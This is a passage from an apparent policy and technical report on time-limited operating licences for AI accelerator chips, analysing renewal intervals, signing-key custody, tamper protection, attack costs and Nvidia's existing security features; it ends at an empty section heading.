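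Petrie and colleagues describe a more permissive fallback for a related problem. They worry that required firmware updates could force owners to accept ever stricter rules, so they suggest letting any chip return to a permanently approved version that enforces only a basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. A licensing scheme could use the same fallback when renewals stop. A university with a few chips would never lose the use of them through an official's mistake, while a developer of large models would still have to stop. The fallback therefore makes sense for an agreement about large training runs. It makes very little sense for export control, because a smuggler could sell chips for small clusters indefinitely.

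### The load on the authority

Issuing a daily licence to each of a million chips takes about 12 signatures a second, which ordinary servers can handle. Petrie's 2025 design would need about 23,000 a second under his assumptions, because every security block on a chip needs its own signature.

The peak rate of renewals can be far higher than the average. If a million 30-day licences all expired on the first of the month and their owners applied for renewal in the final hour, the authority would have to sign 278 licences a second. An outage in that hour could also stop all million chips from renewing in time. Staggered expiry dates avoid both problems.

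The authority should stagger expiry dates between sites, but not always within one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips whose licences expire evenly over 30 days, with no early renewal. About 333 expire each day, so a one-day failure of renewals stops 333 chips. If each chip answers users' questions independently, the site loses about 3 percent of its capacity, which customers may not notice. If all the chips work on one training run, losing any of them stops the run. A common expiry date is better for such a run, because the operator has one changeover a month to watch instead of 30.

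Staggering expiry dates also changes how an emergency stop unfolds. Suppose licences last 30 days and chips hold no spare licences. If all licences expire on the same date, every licensed chip can keep running until then, and they all stop together. If the dates are evenly staggered, chips start stopping immediately, and half are still running after 15 days. Averaged over when the order might come, the total computing done after it is the same either way, but staggering takes effect sooner and gives nobody a reason to time a project around a monthly deadline.

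A batch licence could reduce the number of signatures. The authority could sign one list of 10,000 device IDs, with a single start date and expiry date, instead of 10,000 separate files for one data centre. Each chip would verify the signature and check that its own ID is on the list. With 64-bit IDs, the list would take up 80 kilobytes, and a million chips in clusters of this size would need 100 signatures per round. No published AI-chip proposal described so far works this way. One faulty list would stop the whole site. All the chips on a list would also have to expire on the same date, but the operator of a training cluster wants that anyway.

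### Fuses and the shortest possible licence

If a chip records each licence by blowing a one-time fuse, the number of spare fuses limits how short its licences can be. Over five years, 60 fuses are enough for a new licence about every 30 days, 20 are enough for one about every 91 days, and 300 are enough for one about every six days.

Petrie suggests larger allowances for chips with few fuses. This would lengthen the authority's exposure window on older hardware, which is also the most likely to have weak protection against tampering.

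Restarts make the limit tighter for his clock-cycle licences, because each restart discards the current licence and the next one uses another fuse. If a chip with 30-day licences restarts at random times, once a month on average, a licence lasts only 19 days on average, and sixty fuses run out in about three years. After that the chip couldn't record another licence, and a lawful owner couldn't use the accelerator unless the designers had provided another method, such as a fresh request to the authority at every start.

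A chip that uses calendar licences need not blow a fuse for each renewal. It already rejects an expired licence by its date, and needs the record of licence numbers mainly in case somebody sets the timer back. So it could accept a new licence every day but blow a fuse only once a month, and reject licences from any earlier month. Sixty fuses would then support daily licences for five years. An owner who managed to reset the timer could reuse the current month's licences, but would be no better off than with a monthly licence. This combination seems the best use of scarce fuses, although its daily precision depends on a working trusted timer.

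### Delivery to a connected data centre

A licence is easier to deliver than most security-critical files because it contains no secret and works on only one chip. Petrie and colleagues say that licences can be sent over any channel. An attacker who intercepts a licence can't use it, but can do harm by blocking its delivery.

Petrie divides the work between the regulator and the manufacturer. The owner sends the regulator a list of device IDs, perhaps with details such as the chips' location and purpose. If the regulator approves, it signs the licences and passes them to the manufacturer, whose existing servers distribute them to owners. This way the regulator doesn't have to run a worldwide download service, and the manufacturer can't approve a licence by mistake. Petrie would rather manufacturers didn't decide whether to approve licences, partly because refusing a customer could bring them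 bad publicity.

At the data centre, a management server could collect the files and load them onto the chips. It should also check which licences each chip has accepted, because a file may reach the building but not the chip. The server could then warn of a failed renewal on day 20, before the chip stops on day 30.

The authority must also decide how closely to examine each application. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests automatic approval in normal conditions and refusal in high-risk cases, for example when a chip has moved to a prohibited country or has links to a banned organisation. Automatic approval is probably unavoidable for weekly or daily licences. But if applications are not examined, a buyer who has sold his server can write a program to keep requesting licences for it, and a thousand requests take him hardly more effort than one. Ansari describes renewable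 licences as a way to turn a one-time check at the point of sale into continuing enforcement, but this works only if the authority receives new information between renewals.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the authority could issue each new licence only if auditors have received evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules. The renewal interval would then set the timetable for audits. A monthly licence would give auditors a few weeks to ask questions. With a daily licence, they would need software to judge the evidence, or would have to let renewals continue while they caught up.

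### Sites without a network connection

Some data centres, for example at military sites, are air-gapped, meaning that no network connects their computers to the outside. Petrie suggests that their owners collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. Somebody then carries the signed licences in on a storage device. Assuming 200 bytes per licence, a month of daily licences for 10,000 chips comes to 60 megabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

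*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper about restrictions on access to AI models, proposes that chips check their licences offline and renew them whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. If chips rely on physical deliveries, the time between deliveries determines how long they must be able to run without new approval. A monthly delivery, for example, has to include at least a month's permission. Splitting that permission into 30 daily licences doesn't shorten the period, because the owner receives them all at once and can keep running the chips until the last one expires.

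A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, would allow more frequent deliveries. Petrie and colleagues suggest using one to send licences into a secure site without letting data out. The authority could then deliver a new licence every day, and the site would need spare licences only to cover a fault in the link.

The diode suits calendar licences best, because they require nothing from the chip after the owner has registered its ID. Signed reports of used licences would need a separate way out, perhaps a monthly file that the site's security staff inspect before releasing it. Licences issued in response to a chip's random number need an outward message for every renewal and every restart, so the diode can't support them. An air-gapped site that refuses to send reports could still use calendar licences safely, but it could build up a hidden stock of licences for an amount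 of work.

### Emergency channels

Petrie suggests a satellite link as one of the emergency channels if the network fails. Calendar licences for 10,000 chips, at 200 bytes each, come to two megabytes, which even a slow satellite telephone connection at 2,400 bits per second could deliver in under two hours. In his 2025 design, however, each chip must send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers before the authority can reply. That is 100 megabytes for the cluster, which would take nearly four days to send over the same link.

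The authority could also prepare an emergency message, short enough to read out over the telephone, that extended all the licences at one site by, say, a week. But anyone who obtained such a message could keep a whole cluster running, so each message should name the site's chips or an existing batch licence, and work only once.

A fault at the authority itself is harder to handle, because a satellite link doesn't help if nobody can sign. One answer is to sign some licences in advance and leave them with an independent custodian, who releases them only after confirming that the authority has suffered a fault and hasn't refused the owner, which the chip can't check. This protects the owner against a long outage without giving him the spare licences, and the exposure window stays short unless the custodian is careless or corrupt.

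If several governments must sign each licence, a disagreement can block renewals just as an outage can. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers extending the lifetime of existing firmware when the parties who approve updates disagree. Automatically extending operating licences would stop one government from shutting down everyone's chips by withholding its signature, but the power to force a halt may have been that government's reason for joining.

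### The intervals that proposals name

Intervals in published designs range from a day to three months. Some are for firmware updates rather than operating licences, but in either case the chip stops if the owner misses the deadline.

| Source | What the owner must renew | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 design | A licence for clock cycles | 10^15 cycles in the sample licence, or 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz |
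| Petrie, 2025 design | A licence for each security block | Daily for blocks that count with fuses, monthly for blocks without cryptography |
| Petrie and colleagues | Firmware, or a licence naming the lowest permitted version | Three months as an example, adjustable |
| Aarne and Petrie | Firmware | One month at first as an example, longer once the firmware is stable |
| Chandra and colleagues | A licence with a budget and dates | Until the next round of decisions |

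The figures for chips are examples or assumptions used to size circuits, and none comes from a trial. The three-month interval looks too long for an emergency halt, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10^25 operations in that time. It would be acceptable for countering smuggling if owners held no spares. The daily interval puts a heavy load on everyone and gains little unless operators can also repair faults within a day or two.

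For export control, a 30-day calendar licence that owners can renew from day 20 seems a sensible starting point. It needs 12 renewals a year, fits within 60 fuses, and limits a smuggler to 40 days of use once the authority stops renewing. For an agreement that might require a sudden halt, five-day licences with two spares would cut the maximum to 15 days. A regulator could begin with the longer schedule and shorten it after recording for a year or two how often renewals fail and how long repairs take.

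## Protecting the firmware, the keys and the hardware

A licence's time limit does not restrict an owner who can bypass the check. How hard the check must be to bypass depends on who might try, how much they can spend and whether they mind being discovered.

### Three kinds of adversary

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism, even a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. It distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, adversaries spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot and don't care who finds out.

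| Setting | Example | What the licence check must withstand | What inspections add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | A cloud company that wants to skip a renewal | Copied licences, old firmware, altered settings | An occasional audit is enough of a threat |
| Covertly adversarial | A party to an agreement that secretly wants more computing | Costly physical attacks that leave no obvious trace | A good chance of finding the traces |
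| Openly adversarial | The buyer of a smuggled server | Any attack the buyer can afford, however much damage it leaves | Nothing, because no inspector sees the chip |

Export control is the most immediate use for operating licences and one of the hardest to secure. No inspector will visit the data centre of someone who buys a smuggled server, so the buyer can break seals and ruin a few chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

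Ansari groups attackers by their resources. Commercial companies mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence-checking logic. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack selected chips physically, and states have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits or reconstruct its design. Petrie intends his 2025 design mainly to resist a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. He treats resisting an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal.

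### The cost of unlocking thousands of chips

A laboratory that unlocks one accelerator gains very little, because a large training run needs thousands. If a bypass costs F dollars to develop and c dollars to apply to each chip, unlocking N chips costs F + cN dollars, and the defender should care most about the per-chip cost, c.

Suppose Petrie's attackers spend their whole $1 billion on development and can then unlock each chip for almost nothing. For 10,000 chips, that comes to $100,000 each. The servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case cost about $67,500 per accelerator if each server held eight, so the bypass would cost more than the hardware. For 660,000 chips, Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled capacity in H100-equivalents, it would cost only about $1,500 each. Once somebody sold or published the method, other owners could use it without paying for the research. If the bypass instead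 took $50,000 of work on each chip, the cost per chip would not fall as more were unlocked.

Rohlf (2024), in a sceptical essay on hardware controls for AI, argues that any such mechanism must make a bypass extremely costly, with a total cost that rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip shares a software flaw that lets an attacker run his own code, one discovery unlocks them all cheaply. The attacker must repeat much of the work for each chip if every chip has a different key that can only be extracted with custom equipment.

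Physical modification can also become routine. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. If an owner could bypass the licence check by rearranging components on a circuit board, a similar assembly line could do it in volume. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that they compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. Changing circuits inside the chip would be much harder to do on that scale.

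Ansari's standard is that circumvention should cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance. This works for a company that can apply for a licence, but a buyer barred from owning the chip can't comply, so it compares the cost of a bypass with the cost of renting chips abroad or buying chips that need no licence. Rohlf warns that if any sufficiently powerful chip lacks the mechanism, an adversary will choose that one.

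### Old and flawed firmware

Rollback protection becomes necessary as soon as the manufacturer corrects its first security mistake. Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an owner run without a licence, and version 8 fixes it. A typical scheme stops the chip from loading version 7 again as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a security number inside the signed firmware file and raises it whenever a release fixes a serious flaw.
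2. When the chip starts, it compares that number with a minimum recorded in one-time fuses and rejects any file with a lower number.
3. Once the new firmware has started successfully, the chip blows a fuse to raise the minimum.

The chip must raise the minimum security number last, because if it did so first and the new firmware turned out to be faulty, it would have no acceptable version left to load. Keeping the security number separate from the ordinary version number saves fuses. With one fuse per security fix, 32 fuses would allow a fix about every eight weeks for five years.

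Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to version 7, but it doesn't force him to upgrade from it. CNAS proposes a security module that forces users to install fixes, and a licence that names the lowest acceptable firmware version has much the same effect. Both put pressure only on owners who want to keep their chips licensed. Someone who already has a smuggled chip running version 7 has no reason to install version 8, and can exploit the flaw for as long as the hardware lasts.

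The manufacturer usually can't fix a flaw in the first code that a chip runs, because that code is made permanent at the factory to stop anyone from replacing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced. At $540,000 per eight-accelerator server, replacing the servers in a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $675 million.

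The best protection against such flaws is to keep the critical code small. Rohlf notes that protected software on chips often contains memory errors because developers usually write it in C, which doesn't prevent a program from writing outside its own area of memory. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, for the most security-critical components, but doubt that anyone could prove every part of a system correct. A licence check is a good candidate because it only reads a few fields, compares some numbers and verifies a signature. But the proof would cover only the code as written, and an attacker who can disturb the chip's circuits may be able to make the chip do something other than what the code specifies.

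### Custody of the signing keys

A thief with the licensing key can sign a valid licence for every chip that trusts the key, at almost no cost per chip and without attacking any of the chips. If the licence check is in firmware, the manufacturer's firmware-signing key is just as valuable. A regulator would therefore gain little by keeping its own key in a vault if the manufacturer kept the firmware key on an office server.

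Petrie recommends certified hardware security modules, protected devices that store a private key and compute signatures internally, so the key never has to leave. An intruder who can send requests to such a device may still get licences signed without stealing the key. The authority should therefore limit the number of signatures and compare them with its register of chips. With a million chips and monthly licences, it would sign about 33,000 a day, so 10,000 extra licences would be obvious from a count. But if a thief had a copy of the key, the forged licences would leave no record at the authority, which might learn of them only when a chip reported an unissued licence number.

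Requiring several parties to sign makes theft much harder, but it also makes renewals more likely to fail. As an example with invented figures, suppose that five independent keyholders each have a 5 percent chance of losing their key to the same group of thieves during the life of the chips, and a 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign on any given renewal day.

| Signatures required | Chance that the thieves can forge licences | Chance that a renewal fails |
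|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys looks like the best choice here, especially as a failed renewal needn't stop a chip if the keyholders have ten days to try again. But the calculation depends on the keyholders being independent. If all five bought the same model of security module and it had a serious flaw, thieves could steal all five keys almost as easily as one.

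The chip could store all five public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties could use a threshold signature, in which each contributes a part and the chip checks the combined result against a single public key. A threshold signature works well if the public key is fixed in the chip's wiring, because when a member joins or leaves, the parties can redistribute their shares of the signing key without changing the chip.

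Ansari rates a related idea, joint cryptographic approval of training runs, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and open questions include who should sign, what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer and how much delay the process would add. Delay matters less for a licence that the parties can sign ten days early than for a training run waiting to start.

Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into 20 batches, one stolen key would expose 50,000 of them. This helps only if the authority stores the keys separately, because otherwise one break-in could expose all 20 keys.

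Separate keys are also awkward to combine with Petrie's preference for fixing the public key in the chip's wiring. The factory prints that wiring using masks, so each new key needs at least one new mask. The manufacturer could instead write the key into fuses after production, but Petrie avoids this because somebody might program the wrong key by accident or on purpose. The cheapest compromise would be to change the key whenever the manufacturer revises the chip, since it needs new masks then anyway.

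### Lost keys and hostile authorities

Every full backup of a licensing key makes permanent loss less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal. Splitting the key into shares reduces both risks. If any three of five shares are enough to sign, the authority can still sign after losing two, and a thief would have to steal three.

If the authority permanently loses its private key, the manufacturer could rescue chips that use Petrie's 2024 design by signing firmware that contains a new public key. His 2025 design hardwires the public key, so the manufacturer could rescue those chips only if the designers had included a spare public key and somebody had kept the matching private key safe elsewhere.

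A hostile authority could disable lawful chips by refusing to sign new licences, without stealing or destroying anything. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a well-intentioned authority would attract attackers who wanted to use its power to disrupt legitimate AI work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Expiring licences are enforced by refusing to sign, so requiring more signatures makes a shutdown easier. If m of n parties must sign each licence, n − m + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. That means three refusals under a three-of-five rule but only one under a five-of-five rule, so requiring every government to sign gives each a veto over all the others' computing. A majority rule makes more sense if the parties fear a unilateral shutdown, and a unanimous rule makes sense only if they fear unauthorised computing much more.

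### Induced faults, sensors and enclosures

An attacker with physical access may try to disturb a chip while it checks a licence, so that it skips a test or reaches the wrong result. Designers can make the chip repeat important tests at unpredictable times. They can also represent "locked" and "unlocked" by values that differ in many bits, so that a single error can't turn one into the other. Sensors can detect unusual conditions and withdraw the chip's permission. An attack can still succeed, but these measures can make it unreliable and therefore expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

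O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of physical protection. Tamper-resistant hardware is too expensive for some relevant attackers to defeat, and tamper-proof hardware is too expensive for any of them to defeat. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys. The same enclosure might be tamper-proof if the only relevant attackers are small companies, but only tamper-resistant if they include states.

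An enclosure could surround one accelerator, a server or a whole rack. O'Gara and colleagues describe designs with a fine electrical mesh that detects a break, and others that send radio waves around the inside and monitor the reflections for changes. They also suggest linking several protections so that each checks the others, which would prevent an attacker from studying and defeating them one at a time.

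Most research on tamper protections concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts. A protective enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. It may also stop technicians from replacing failed parts. Staff would have to open a whole-rack enclosure more often because it would contain more parts that need repair, while an enclosure around each accelerator would leave more connections exposed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both the security of existing tamper protections and their compatibility with high-end AI chips as unanswered research questions.

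### Tamper evidence and inspections

CNAS proposes introducing protection in stages. A firmware update could add an early licence check. Tamper-evident hardware could follow in places that inspectors can visit, and later hardware could be nearly tamper-proof, making inspections less important. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

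Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states. A state laboratory can probably open and alter an individual chip whatever its designers do, but even a very capable state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands one by one. Designers should therefore aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material but cannot remotely shut down a facility.

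Inspectors could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If a state had altered 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If it had altered only ten, the chance would fall to 26 percent, but ten unlocked chips would add little to its computing power. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip and that the owner can't swap chips before they arrive.

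Deterrence also depends on the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from cryptography to AI agreements. Under this rule, a covert adversary won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If unlocking the chips were worth $10 million to a company, the penalty would have to exceed about $10.5 million at a 95 percent chance of detection, and about $38 million at 26 percent. For a government that expects a military advantage, it may be impossible to put a price on the penalty.

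Seals can't replace control of the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access controls and inspections for its monitoring system, rather than relying on seals or hardware keys alone. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of checks on agreements. One uses security features built into chips, and three others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Those three could help against a bypass that requires a lot of physical work, because the people doing that work could report it. Baker and colleagues caution that whether whistleblowing succeeds depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

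Ansari's case is convincing for sites that inspectors can visit. It barely applies to the buyer in Shanghai, whose chips nobody will inspect. It also fails if a state openly leaves an agreement, because the state no longer needs to hide its attacks. The chips' resistance to tampering then determines how long the state needs to get them running again after their licences expire.

### Defeating thousands of security blocks

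Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make every chip expensive to unlock, without depending on an enclosure. Someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once, but Petrie argues that someone attacking his design has to defeat block after block without ruining the chip.

The argument is strong for attacks that alter the circuits one at a time. As an example with invented figures, suppose an attacker must change each of 10,000 blocks, each change takes ten minutes and 99.9 percent of changes succeed. Altering one chip would take 69 days of machine time, and the chip would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving. Petrie adds that the circuits in advanced AI chips are too small for the most common editing tools to alter precisely, and his design places security transistors right next to the ones that do useful work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such tools are becoming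 cheaper and more capable, so a chip that resists them today may not do so throughout its working life.

Petrie says in his introduction that an attacker must defeat every block, but in his description of the design he says the majority. The number depends on the layout. Manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty sections switched off, so if each block controlled only its own section, somebody who unlocked a tenth of the sections might have a slow but usable chip. If the blocks controlled routes that all the data had to use, a few locked ones could make the whole chip useless.

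Petrie therefore calls for an audit to confirm that every path for computation and data passes through several blocks. The auditors would also have to check whether the circuits manufacturers include for testing and repair could be used to bypass the blocks.

His argument about induced faults holds only if the attacker has to fool every block at the same time. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of fooling a block, the chance of fooling 1,000 independent blocks at once is one in 10^1000. But if each fooled block stays unlocked while the attacker works on the others, the attacker needs only about 10,000 attempts on average.

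Petrie proposes detectors that reset a block's allowance when they detect such a disturbance, which could undo the attacker's earlier successes. But the detectors would have to give very few false alarms. If the detector in each block gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have one about every 37 days, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips would have one about every five minutes. Each false alarm could interrupt a training run until the affected block received a new licence. To limit the cluster to one false alarm a month, each detector could give only one in about eight million years. Requiring several detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker might then be able to disturb one block without triggering a response.

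Design flaws are a more serious problem for the redundancy argument. If all 10,000 blocks are copies of the same circuit and that circuit accepts some invalid licence, an attacker needs to find only one mistake. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from the same logical design, which may help against physical attacks but would copy a logical error into every layout. He also suggests combining blocks that use different cryptography or none, which deals with logical errors much better.

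That variety makes accidental failures more likely. Suppose a chip has four types of block, and each type independently has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that lets attackers through and a 5 percent chance of one that locks out lawful owners. Attackers would have about a one in 160,000 chance of getting through all four, but there would be an 18.5 percent chance that at least one type locks out lawful owners. Engineers would find many such flaws before production. Still, the redundancy that protects a chip from being unlocked also makes it easier to disable, because a failure in a few essential blocks may be enough.

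The blocks also share the logic that collects their random numbers and delivers their licences. Petrie suggests that a small processor already on the chip could do this, and he treats everything outside a block as untrusted. An attacker who controlled that processor couldn't forge a licence, because each block checks the signature itself. But they could stop the chip by withholding licences, or try to hide stolen data among the random numbers. Petrie's security goals include preventing both, so the shared processor needs careful protection.

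Ansari also objects that the blocks are spread across the chip without a protective boundary, whereas a single security processor can sit inside one well-defended enclosure. Another of Ansari's objections is that 40,000 transistors per block may not be enough once designers add fault detectors and circuits that hide variations in power use. The number of extra transistors seems manageable. If each block needed five times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5 percent. Fitting larger blocks among the working circuits without slowing those circuits down could be harder.

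### Compromised suppliers and independent tests

Ansari considers state attacks on the supply chain more dangerous than state attacks on finished chips. Someone who secretly changed the design, or altered chips at the factory or during packaging, could affect an entire production run. Even thousands of security blocks would offer no protection if the change bypassed them all. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that today's trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which chips run sensitive programs, assume an honest manufacturer. Rival governments are unlikely to assume that about each other's suppliers.

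Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of the manufactured chips. Examining one chip could be enough if every chip contained the same hidden change, but if only 1 percent did, auditors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered chip. They would also have to recognise the change. O'Gara and colleagues observe that smaller features and more layers of wiring make a chip harder to attack but also make hidden changes harder to find. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an open research problem.

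Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and published research to conclude that security features in AI chips have unsolved technical problems and face severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. They think states could eventually rely on such features, but expect them to remain vulnerable to circumvention until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They are more cautious about existing technology than Petrie is, but their work concerns checks on international agreements generally and did not test his blocks.

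Petrie reports neither a prototype nor an independent test of his 2025 design. By contrast, the security consultancy NCC Group (2023) has reviewed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that verifies its firmware. One aim of the review was to assess Caliptra's defences against induced faults.

Researchers could begin testing Petrie's blocks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, without manufacturing a new accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using FPGAs to test some protections if AI-chip designers won't cooperate. These tests could reveal errors in the licence logic and show whether thousands of blocks can exchange messages reliably. They couldn't show how well the finished circuits would resist physical changes, because an FPGA's circuits are different. To test that, manufacturers would have to make sample chips and let outsiders attack them. As a starting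 point, CNAS suggests a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips already on sale.

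## What existing hardware provides and what would have to be built

Nvidia already builds most parts of a licence check into its data-centre accelerators, because customers who rent computing power want to protect their data from the companies that run the machines. The main missing part is a protected clock. Nvidia (2022) lists no real-time clock or backup battery in its specifications for the H100 card. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) doesn't mention either when it describes how the H100's generation (Hopper) and its successor (Blackwell) protect data.

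The inventory below covers Nvidia's chips, which are at issue in the smuggling cases. Other manufacturers' accelerators would need the same part-by-part examination before a licensing scheme could include them.

| Part | What Nvidia documents | What a licence check would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Yes, since the V100 | A firmware release that contains the check |
| Rollback protection | Yes, on Ampere cards and the H100 | Proof that the chip can no longer load a version without the check |
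| Unique device key | Yes, on the H100 and Blackwell | A register of chips and their owners |
| Attestation | Yes, on the H100 and Blackwell, but only on some Ampere cards | Fields for the last licence used and the lowest firmware version allowed |
| Protected writable memory | Rollback protection implies it, but the free space is unclear | 60 spare fuse bits for monthly licences over five years |
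| Usage meter | Performance counters | A counter that the owner can't reset |
| Real-time clock with backup power | Not listed for the H100 | A clock, a battery and protection for both |

### The chip, the module and the server

The processor that does the AI arithmetic sits on a module, a circuit board that also carries power circuits and smaller chips. A server holds several modules, often eight, along with general-purpose processors and a management controller that lets staff operate the machine remotely.

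A licence check in the server would be the easiest to avoid, because an H100 card fits a standard slot and its owner could move it to a server without the check. A check on the card itself would move with it, but the owner could still reach the wiring between the card's parts. A check inside the processor would be the hardest to reach.

Nvidia puts security features at two of these levels. The CEC, which checks the H100's firmware, is a separate chip on the module. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a notice about the generation before the H100, describes the CEC as an addition to a "primary Root of Trust" inside the GPU. A root of trust is the component whose checks all the others rely on. When CEC chips ran short, Nvidia introduced versions of the A100 and five other cards without them. These versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lacked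 firmware attestation and key revocation.

Some A100 cards can prove which firmware they run and others cannot, so a licensing authority would have to tell them apart by part number. If somebody stole Nvidia's firmware signing key, Nvidia would have no documented way to make the cards without a CEC reject firmware signed with it.

Nvidia's newest platform, Rubin, extends attestation to a whole rack, and Nvidia says it provides the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, includes a talk on the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Rack-level attestation could let an authority license a rack with a single request. But technicians regularly replace failed parts, and each replacement would change what the authority had approved, so licensing each chip separately seems more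 practical.

### Firmware, keys and attestation

In 2024, Petrie argued that the H100 could support licences, relying on a short passage in a product brief that lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation as features of the CEC. Nvidia later wrote that its data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and that the Turing and Ampere generations added firmware revocation and defences against induced faults. The H100 added measured boot, which records the firmware the chip loads so that the chip can report it later. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hardware also prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. A licence check in that firmware would have the same protection.

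It is less clear how far an owner can roll back the firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use its security modes on certain Hopper systems can't return from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, because this is "not supported". That could mean the hardware blocks the older version, which a licensing authority would need, or only that Nvidia won't help if something goes wrong.

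Device keys are better documented. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and keeps the matching public key. An authority could therefore confirm that a renewal request came from a particular, genuine chip.

Nvidia can also revoke a GPU's certificate, the signed document that authenticates its key. A customer who checks the certificate would then refuse to trust the GPU with confidential data. However, the GPU would still run, because ordinary operation doesn't require attestation. An operating licence would have to prevent a chip from working at all without current approval.

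### A lock that the owner controls

Nvidia's confidential computing mode is the closest documented equivalent of a licence check. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the host computer and runs a customer's programs only after attestation has verified the chip's state. An operating licence would similarly require the chip to pass a check after starting and before becoming available for work.

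Nvidia's confidential computing mode is poorly suited to enforcing a licence because the customer and the server's operator control it. The customer decides whether to accept the GPU's attestation report, and the operator can turn the mode off with a command and a reset. Nvidia designed the mode to protect the customer from the operator, so the company had no reason to make the operator use it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a post about Blackwell, says that attestation typically happens once, at startup. If a licence were also checked only at startup, a chip could keep running after the licence expired, until the next restart.

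The mode also protects against a narrower range of attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback, replayed messages and basic physical attacks, but exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, such as an operator disconnecting the GPU's power. Disconnecting the power interrupts a customer's service, but it also stops a licence timer that has no battery, so the time without power doesn't count towards the licence's expiry. The buyer in Shanghai is an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the physical security of existing trusted execution environments was not designed for such operators.

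Even the existing protection against replayed messages can't be used directly for licences. The GPU and the host count their encrypted messages, and the GPU rejects any that arrive out of order. But the GPU destroys the encryption keys when it resets, so the count protects only one session, whereas a chip must keep a record of used licences for years.

A licence check would probably slow an accelerator less than confidential computing does, because it wouldn't have to encrypt the chip's ordinary work. In Nvidia's tests of a large language model on its B300 system, turning on confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, mainly because of the encryption.

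### Memory, meters and a way to stop

Petrie infers that the H100 has protected non-volatile memory, because it must store its lowest permitted firmware version somewhere the owner can't rewrite. He couldn't establish how much of this memory is free. O'Gara and colleagues think the storage chips normally use for configuration nearly meets the requirements, but a licensing scheme would need to rewrite it more often and protect it better.

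The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. Users can reset these performance counters, and Nvidia disables them in full confidential computing mode because the readings could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A licence meter could avoid this privacy problem by keeping its count private and revealing only whether the allowance had run out.

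The H100 card also has hardware that halves its clock speed when it overheats and shuts the card down if the temperature rises another 3°C. The card refuses to boot if its power connector signals that too little power is available. A licence check might be able to use the same circuits, but Nvidia doesn't say whether firmware could trigger them for other reasons. Halving the speed would also be a much weaker penalty than RAND's proposed cut to 1 percent.

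### Adding the missing clock

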